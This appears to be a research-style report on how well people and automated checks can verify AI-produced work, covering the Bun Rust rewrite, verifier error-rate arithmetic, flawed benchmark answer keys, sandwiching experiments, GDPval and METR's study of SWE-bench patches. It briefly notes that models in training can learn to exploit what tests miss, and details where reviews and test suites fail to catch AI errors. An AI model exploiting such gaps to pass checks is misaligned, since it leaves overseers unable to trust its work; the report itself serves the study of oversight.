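# Mismatch between what AI models can do and what humans can check

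## Doing a task and checking it

AI models now do some work that people can use but struggle to check. The work may be too long to read or too hard for the people who asked for it, and sometimes nobody will know for years whether it was right. The tasks that models do well may increasingly be ones on which people can't reliably tell good work from bad.

A good example is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from one programming language (Zig) into another (Rust). *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, translate the whole program. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, the job took 11 days in May 2026, and the final change added just over a million lines. Reading those lines at five seconds each would take about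 1,400 hours, most of a working year, and five seconds is not long enough to find a subtle bug.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original, but he relied mainly on two other checks. Other copies of Claude reviewed every change, with instructions to assume it was wrong, and a test suite made more than a million comparisons between what the program did and what it should do. Every test passed on all six platforms before he merged the code. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, where something that used to work stopped working, and the team has since fixed them all. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

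So the work was good, and people use it though no one has read all of it. Few projects could repeat this. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the method needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

### Two error rates and one formula

How well a model does a task and how well people can judge the result are separate quantities. Let p be the share of the model's attempts that are good. A check here means any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a piece of work, whether a person, a program or another model carries it out. Grading a check requires the ground truth, which is the correct verdict on each piece of work.

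A check can let bad work through, and it can turn good work away. Its false acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad work that it accepts. Its false rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects, and the remaining share of good work, s, gets through. Someone who has to rely on the results mostly wants to know a third thing, which is how much of the accepted work is good:

share of accepted work that is good = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

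The top line counts the good work that passes, and the bottom line counts all the work that passes. The table shows a check with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 applied to 100 pieces of work from models of different quality. The last row repeats the best model with a much higher f.

| Good pieces in 100 | f | Good pieces accepted | Bad pieces accepted | Accepted work that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 25% |
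| 50 | 0.3 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 90 | 0.3 | 81 | 3 | 96% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 81 | 9 | 90% |

The check is the same in the first three rows, but its approvals go from being wrong three times in four to being nearly always right. The check in the last row adds nothing, because it is as likely to accept bad work as good work. Ninety per cent of the work is good before checking, and so is ninety per cent of the work the check accepts.

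A better model therefore makes accepted work more reliable, unless its remaining errors become sufficiently harder to spot. The threshold is easiest to work out in odds, which Han (2026) uses in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. A check multiplies the odds that a piece of work is good by s/f. If s stays the same, accepted work gets worse only when f grows by a larger factor than the odds p/(1 − p). For example, if a model improves from 80% good to 90% good, the odds rise from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. If f meanwhile triples from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of accepted work that is good falls from 92% to 90%, even though the model makes half as many errors.

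Something like this happens when AI models do the checking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, gave 15 language models problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had the same models judge the solutions without seeing the answers. As the solver got stronger, the judges caught substantially fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its right ones. For example, when GPT-4o screened the answers of a small model, Gemma2-9B, and a larger one, Gemma2-27B, the performance gap between them shrank by 75.7%. The judges were fairly old models. For human judges, there is mostly argument so far. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may miss even when the mistakes are simple to correct.

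Because f depends on who made the errors, Han insists on measuring it with errors from the model whose work needs checking. He cites a test of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when those came from an outside source.

Repeating a weak check helps less than one might hope, because a mistake that gets past the first round is probably the kind that gets past the next. In one of Han's worked examples, half the answers are good, and the check passes every good answer and 30% of the bad ones. If each repetition erred independently, 99.8% of the answers that passed five times in a row would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same bad answer, only 95.3% are correct after five passes, and 98.2% after ten. Han would instead use a different sort of checker, such as a model from another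 family or an outside source of evidence.

### Four ways a check falls short

A check may give the wrong result, require too many resources, come too late, or test something other than what people wanted. These four problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the checkers that developers use in training, reports measured rates of plain error. On a set of mathematics problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If half the answers are right, the formula implies that 71% of the work accepted by the general model is good, compared with 97% for AceMath. The 97% figure is suspect because the wrong answers in the AceMath measurement were synthetic corruptions, the kind of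 test material that Han warns against.

A check can be accurate and still take more time or money than anyone can spend, as a full human reading of the Bun rewrite would. Checking takes so much partly because it has no natural end. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, who observes that people generally know when something they are making is done, but someone looking for errors does not know whether there is one, where it might be or what it would look like. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) predicts that authors will start attaching a checklist showing that several AI models have judged a document accurate, logical and novel. That check would take little time or money, but its value would depend on the models' own s and f.

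Sometimes people learn whether an assessment was right only after they have acted on it. The surest evidence about whether a very capable AI system is safe to release is how it behaves once released. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an over-optimistic assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the error. In most of science a late correction is still useful, but here it might come after the system has caused harm.

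Finally, a check can give a correct result but test the wrong thing. One of Bun's regressions came from a placeholder that Claude had left in the code, which cut the number of long filenames the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The test suite passed, and then real projects ran into the limit. Reading the test results more carefully would not have helped, because the tests that ran gave correct results. Only a different test would have caught the problem. If ground truth means what users wanted from the program, misses like this one belong in f along with ordinary errors.

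### Whether checking is easier than doing

Much of the hope for supervising capable AI rests on the idea that checking a task takes less effort than doing it. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this difference in effort the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers is close to symmetric, since checking the sum more or less means doing it again. Some tasks take more effort to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but learning whether it does most people any good would take years.

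Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and nobody has to read the code if there are enough test cases. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, which is worthwhile when the same check can be used on many attempts. Bun already had tests, written in a language that the rewrite did not touch. The Instagram example is weaker than it seems, because a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site is leaking passwords.

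John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. He traces the intuition that it is to computer science, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe that some of those problems are very hard to solve. If they are right, this shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. As a counterexample outside NP, he points out that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

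Several commenters thought the example unfair because whoever asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or demand a proof, which is easy to check. Another commenter proposed a cleaner case, in which someone multiplies two large primes and sends only the product. Anyone can do the multiplication, but the recipient has to factor the product to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The recipient can ask for proof here too, and the sender can provide it by supplying the primes.

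Proof is harder to give when the claim is that nothing is wrong. One commenter granted that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but argued that it is quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, and that AI systems could write the reports. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, makes the same case for large AI-written codebases in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says he would find it much easier to judge whether a suspected bug is real than to discover it himself. The objection in the thread was that confirming a reported bug does not show that no bugs remain. If people fix each reported bug until the reports stop, they learn only that the reviewer could not find any more.

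Another exchange was about how good a check has to be. One side argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that if a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation work. The two sides disagreed about how low f in the formula must be, and that depends on how much harm a single false acceptance does.

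In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth named the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the person he disagreed with and used household goods as an example. He believes most things in his house are bad in ways he did not notice when he bought them and would have paid to avoid. A commenter replied that buyers have little time for each purchase and still gain enormously from not having to invent everything themselves. That seems right, and a buyer who overlooks a fridge's flaw would hardly do better by building one. But this shows only that checking is easier than making, and a person who delegates work also needs the check to be good enough.

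The same discussion produced a better argument for Wentworth's side. Suppose an AI gives a shopper a mathematical proof that one particular fridge is the best choice by the shopper's own long-term values. The shopper cannot tell whether the proof starts from correct assumptions about those values, so it doesn't settle which fridge to buy. Outsourced code has a milder form of the problem, because stating exactly what the code should do, in a language that verification software accepts, can take as much work as writing the code. The commenters have the stronger case where someone can state what counts as success and the maker can attach evidence, while Wentworth has the stronger case where nobody can write the requirement down or where the work must have no flaws at all. Many ordinary questions of fact fall between these cases, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes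 that catching some false claims takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer.

### Training on a program's verdict and training on human judgement

Developers also use checks to train models, and the kind of check available determines the kind of training they can use. If a program can check a task, they can use automatically scored training, in which the model makes many attempts, a test suite, answer key or proof checker scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program can score many attempts with little effort and by a fixed standard, which is one reason Wei thinks that tasks that are easier to check are easier to train models on. People still choose what the program tests, so it can score consistently but fail to test what matters, as with Bun's filenames.

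Oversight-dependent training takes its reward from human judgement. People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings and do most of the scoring. This training can be used for essays, advice and anything else people have opinions on, but it also inherits their blind spots. Leike gives the example of an entire codebase written by a model, which people could not reliably evaluate because they are not good at finding subtle bugs.

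Some tasks can't be scored by a program or judged reliably by people. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise when it has no clear criteria of success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph meets only the first condition, because nobody can write down exact rules for it but people do it well. The flaws must be systematic because asking more people tends to cancel out scattered mistakes but not shared ones. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium that carried light waves, so polling more of them would not have exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues consider much AI safety research hard to supervise, such as deciding what a model's behaviour in laboratory tests implies about its behaviour in the world. They argue that human approval does not show that work on such tasks is correct.

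## How to measure whether people can check a model's work

Researchers who want to measure how well people check work need a source of correct verdicts other than the people being tested. They can use an answer key, ask an expert, or plant errors and see who finds them. Some studies don't use correct verdicts and measure only whether reviewers agree with each other or how long they take.

### Known answers

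The most direct design uses problems with an answer key. People accept or reject each of a model's solutions without seeing the key. The researcher counts the wrong solutions they accepted and the right ones they rejected, which gives f and s. If a task has no key, an expert's verdict can replace it. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to judge AI-written code that had passed automatic tests.

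A simpler variant has people answer the questions themselves. David Rein and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. PhD-level experts got 65% right, and skilled non-experts got 34% right even though they could search the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives the same figure for experts. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the non-experts did only nine points better than chance.

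Both figures probably describe a wider set of questions than Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers now report. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the subset contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one in three non-experts got right. Experts could hardly have scored as low as 65% on questions chosen that way. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on Diamond, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because the leading scores are all so high. Since the 65% seems to come from different questions, the gap between the two scores does not measure the model's lead over PhDs, though its lead over non-experts is much clearer.

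In GPQA, Rein and colleagues found that capable people with a search engine mostly can't answer certain questions, so they can't check a model's answers to those questions by working them out independently. GPQA did not test whether people can check an answer they are given. A physicist who can't solve a chemistry problem might still notice that a model's solution contradicts itself, or might believe a fluent wrong one. Choosing questions that experts got right makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it removes the questions on which experts erred or disagreed, where checking is hardest.

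### Wrong answers in the key

Humanity's Last Exam shows how unreliable an answer key can be. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the 2,500-question test in *Humanity's Last Exam* as a harder successor to tests like GPQA. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, then sent them to expert reviewers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that those reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer in full.

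Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A correct answer won't match a wrong key, so the organisers count it as a failure and keep the question. Suppose contributors send in 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 70 of the other 95. The organisers keep 30 questions, and a sixth of them are faulty. If better models correctly answer 90 of the 95, the organisers keep ten questions, and half of them are faulty.

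Before finalising the questions in April 2025, Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, removed errors that the public had reported, but many remained. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, had experts examine the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that 29% (plus or minus 3.7 points) had answers that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted. Scale AI then ran its own check on a health-focused subset and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

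In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, later checked all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. After the repairs, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, about a quarter of all the questions had such an error. That is close to what the other audits found and suggests that many of the 1,143 repairs were minor. Human experts made the final decisions, but models attempted each question and proposed repairs, which could have biased the new answer keys towards the answers models tend to give.

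HLE-Diamond, a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to the company's October 2026 announcement of its Intelligence Index v5. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on the original exam. The best score in the paper that introduced the exam, in January 2025, was 8%. If a fifth of the original answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80%, so the original exam has little room left to distinguish better models.

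Wrong keys do more damage to studies of human checkers, and the damage grows as models improve. Suppose ten of 100 questions have wrong keys and a model answers 90 of the 100 correctly. About nine of its correct answers fall on questions with wrong keys, so the researcher marks 19 answers wrong, including those nine and ten real mistakes. A perfect checker would accept nine of the 19, which the study would report as a false acceptance rate of 47%. If the model answered only ten questions correctly, the same keys and checker would produce a rate of about 1%. A researcher who compared the two models would wrongly conclude that people had become far worse at checking.

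### Planted errors

When work has no answer key, a researcher can take a version believed to be sound, insert errors and see which ones reviewers find. This method suits long documents and programs, and it can show which kinds of mistake people miss. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they missed 20% of errors of that kind.

Researchers can also use the result to estimate how many unplanted errors the reviewers missed. Reviewers who catch 80% of the planted errors and also find eight real ones have probably missed about two more real ones, provided that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Real errors are often harder to find, because the researcher plants mistakes that come to mind, while a model's remaining mistakes are the ones that got past its training and testing. Han's warning about borrowed errors applies here too. Reviewers who know they are in an experiment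 may also search harder than usual. And if a reviewer reports a real error that the researcher had overlooked, the study will record it as a false alarm unless somebody recognises that it is real.

### Non-experts judged against experts

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment, known as sandwiching, for cases where a model knows more than the people supervising it. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or their books. At the end of each round, experts judge how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's example, people without clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. The experiment measures the gap between what the non-experts achieve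 and what experts would have achieved with the same model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They replaced the experts with existing answer keys and used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams, and the other covered 5,000-word stories that participants had five minutes to consult. Without help, participants averaged 57.2% on the exams and 48.6% on the stories, compared with published estimates of 90% and 93.5% for experts. Talking to a language model raised their scores considerably.

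The experiment is hard to set up properly. One of the five people in each group scored far above the rest without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories), so Bowman and colleagues left both out. The design does need people who lack the relevant skill, but removing the best performers makes it harder to notice when a model's help is useless. The 90% for exam experts was a guess at what a committee of experts would score, since nobody had measured it. Unlike real supervisors, participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method of questioning the model was reliable enough to use.

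Experts are also expensive to include. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who request software in plain language and notes that judging the finished programs directly would take substantial expertise.

### Repeated review and agreement

Comparing the errors that two reviewers find in the same work gives an estimate of how many they both missed, even without an answer key. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a report, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the report contains about 30, and about five are missing from both lists. This estimate is too low if the reviewers share a blind spot, because the overlap doesn't reflect errors that neither can see.

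Often reviewers give only a verdict, and the study reports how often the verdicts match. That percentage can flatter them. Consider two graders, A and B, who judge the same 100 pieces of work. Each accepts 80, and they agree on 80:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 |

A and B agree on 80% of the pieces, but B accepts half of the 20 that A rejects. Graders who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever they think of the work. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by calculating how often the graders would agree if each gave out the same number of acceptances at random. Here they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

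kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the graders had each accepted half the work and still agreed 80% of the time, kappa would have been 0.6. Kappa also depends on how much of the work is bad. Two graders who are each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, have a kappa of about 0.81 when half the work is bad and 0.45 when only 5% is bad. So a low kappa doesn't prove that the graders are careless, and a study that reports kappa should also report how much work the graders accepted.

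Agreement between graders limits what a study can show about a check, because the check can't look better than the verdicts used to grade it. If a grader is right 90% of the time, a perfect check will match that grader only 90% of the time, and the study will count the other 10% as the check's mistakes. Two such graders agree 82% of the time if their mistakes are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Taking the majority verdict of three such graders raises accuracy to about 97%, but only if their mistakes are independent. Shared misconceptions raise agreement without improving accuracy.

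### Professionals comparing AI and human work

Nobody can write an answer key for most office work, so studies rely on professionals' judgment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, collected tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their real work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour. Removing the labels did not completely hide the source, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally included its own name.

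Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models in the study, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human version or better. The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Tossing a coin between the two versions would give 50%. If there is always a right answer, then by the arithmetic above each grader would be right roughly 82% of the time. But there may not always be one, because the graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and two competent accountants can want different things from a spreadsheet. The agreement figure doesn't distinguish differences of taste from mistakes.

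In the same study, other experts reviewed the pieces where GPT-5's work had lost to the human's. They favoured the model's version in 23% of their ratings. They rated the model's work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and catastrophic about 3% of the time. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. Graders may therefore agree less as models improve. That wouldn't necessarily mean their judgement had got worse, since work of similar quality is harder to rank, but it would make each judgement less informative.

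More recent rankings on these tasks mostly use AI judges. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which covers models released up to November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating at 1866, but the next two models (1857 and 1856) are too close to separate from it. The ratings compare models with one another, on a scale that sets a DeepSeek model at 1600, so they don't measure how often a professional would now prefer the AI's work to a colleague's. AI judges are about as consistent as the human graders were. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three of them agreed with each other 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, though this may come from shared habits. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader on GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time overall, and less often on the output of capable OpenAI models.

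### Time to check against time to do

Researchers can measure the asymmetry of verification by comparing how long it takes to review work with how long it would take to do it. In the GDPval study, professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt, so checking took a little over a quarter as long.

That ratio determines when it is worth trying a model at all. Suppose a professional reviews the model's attempt and does the whole task personally if the attempt isn't good enough. If w is the share of attempts that are good enough, the average time is

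109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes,

plus a few minutes for the model to run. This beats 404 only if w is greater than 109/404, or 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an attempt as good enough if graders preferred it to the human version. GPT-4o managed that 12.5% of the time, so a professional who tried it first would have taken about 15% longer than one who ignored it. With GPT-5, at 39%, the professional would have worked 1.12 times as fast.

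The calculation assumes that every review is correct, which is generous given that graders agree only 71% of the time. A reviewer who skims looks more efficient but lets more errors through, so a time ratio means little without f and s. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as the paper acknowledges. The task times were professionals' estimates, while software recorded the review times. Graders could also compare rival versions, whereas someone checking a model's work on the job usually has only one.

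### Work beyond the experts

Experts supply the ground truth in most of these studies, either by writing the answer key or by judging the results, so the studies are least informative about work that experts can't judge. A sandwiching experiment measures how well non-experts manage when a model knows more than they do. Applying the result to experts who face a model more capable than themselves assumes that the two gaps are alike, which the experiment can't test.

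One way to test people's verdicts is to record them now and compare them with later outcomes. Reviewers might judge a drug candidate before the trial, or a business plan before the first year's accounts. This is slow, and people mostly see outcomes only for work they accepted. If reviewers reject a good drug candidate, nobody runs the trial, so they don't find out they were wrong. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a single outcome is weak evidence about a single verdict.

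The other way is to use work that someone settled later. A researcher could compare referees' opinions of a proof with the result when software eventually checked every step, or show reviewers the evidence on a scientific dispute as it stood before the decisive experiment. The researcher has the answers immediately and can include questions that experts at the time failed to answer correctly, such as whether the aether exists. However, reviewers must not know how the dispute ended, which is hard to arrange for a famous case and harder still for an AI judge trained on textbooks. The supply of settled questions also varies by field. Bowkis and colleagues note that later work corrects mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Settled questions are those for which somebody found a good test, so error rates measured on them probably underestimate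 the error rates on questions that still lack one.

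## Checking code with tests and human review

Code is easier to check than most work because a computer can run it and programmers already routinely read one another's changes before adopting them. Tests and human review catch different faults. AI models now write code so fast that reviewers struggle to keep up, which leaves more of the checking to tests.

### What a test suite accepts

A test suite accepts any program that gives the expected results on the chosen inputs, whatever else the program does. Suppose a function that should sort lists is tested on a short list, an empty one and one with duplicates. A version that passes all three tests might still take an hour on a list of a million items, or overwrite a file that another program uses.

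SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programmers, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that someone has since fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain that some of the tests failed before the human fix and must now pass, which shows that the bug is gone. Others passed before and must still pass, which guards against side effects. However, the benchmark runs only the test files that came with the original fix, so it can miss a patch that breaks something in a distant part of the project.

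Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct patch fails if it has no function with that name. OpenAI calls such tests overly strict. In another task, the original fix to the mathematics library SymPy dealt with three problems, and the tests check all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

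Low-coverage tests check too little of what the task asked for, so an incomplete fix can pass. This raises the false acceptance rate, while overly strict tests raise the false rejection rate. False acceptance matters more in training, where models can learn to exploit what the tests miss.

### What reviewers look for

A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues read and comment on before somebody merges it into the shared code. Reviewers look for bugs that the tests missed. They also check whether the change is secure, affects anything else, fits the rest of the code and will make sense to the next person who reads it.

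Many of these questions require knowledge of the project. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. One developer explained that in a project that mixes old and new code, a change should follow the new patterns, which AI tools can't always identify. Another complained that models tend to add things nobody needs, which the team then has to maintain.

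Reviewers also judge patches on more than whether they work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals pairs of AI-written patches for security holes. All the patches had passed the relevant tests. Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that explained the fix clearly, kept the original behaviour and looked easy to install. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two patches. Most ignored this, but there were signs of a tendency to switch to the supposedly human patch, and some participants admitted the bias. A reviewer's approval is therefore an imperfect measure of whether code is correct, even when the reviewer understands it.

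Security is hard to test because ordinary tests check that a feature works as intended, not whether an attacker could misuse it. Estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure depend heavily on which code the researchers examine. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in more than 73% of the snippets that AI tools wrote for security-relevant scenarios. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Sami (2025) examined 2,315 snippets from developers' real conversations with GPT models, found only 56 vulnerabilities, and concluded that AI-written code was about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' own. The lower figure is probably closer to the average for everyday code, much of which does nothing that interests an attacker.

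Researchers can measure maintainability directly by asking someone else to change the code. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some of them added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended that code without AI. Code written with AI help was not significantly harder or easier to extend than code written without it. People worked alongside the assistant in this experiment, so the result may not carry over to code that an AI agent writes alone.

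### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would satisfy maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human ones without being told which were which. They worked on GitHub, where such reviews normally happen, and decided as they would in real life. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

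The projects had merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over details. Some patches were also old, and a project's standards can change over time. Brand and Denain note that half of the benchmark's tasks date from 2020 or earlier.

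METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It treats every human patch as good and assumes maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean 41% of the patches were good, instead of 50%. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted AI scores too low.

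Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke other code or did not solve the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. The reasons for failure varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

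The difference looks larger when METR expresses it in working time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. Both estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are short, so METR trusts only the broad conclusion that tests overstate the length of task a model can do.

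Whether the gap is growing matters more for this report. Across the five models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance. The table gives METR's estimates for different parts of the data, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Data | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points a year |
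|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only the best models of their time, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but it grows in only some of them, and the growth mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at release. Part of the unadjusted trend, which looks firmer, would appear even if the tests were perfect. If maintainers accept only 68% of good patches, their acceptance rate rises by 0.68 points for every point of real improvement, so it falls further behind the test score as models improve. The study is therefore good evidence that tests accept a lot of work that experts would send back, but weak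 evidence that this is getting worse.

METR lists several limits of its study. The most important is that the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and the standards of open-source projects may change as AI writes more of the code.

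No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, though models have improved a great deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence from real projects is less controlled. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories, but there are no matching test scores to compare with that rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that many of the company's staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. These staff were judging their own company's product and knew which code Claude had written.

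### Faulty tests in the benchmarks

METR's comparison assumes that any patch that fails the tests is invalid. Its maintainers checked a small number of failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. But larger audits have found many tests that could reject valid patches.

In 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 is invalid, about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. They reached the 10% figure by assuming a similar share among tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

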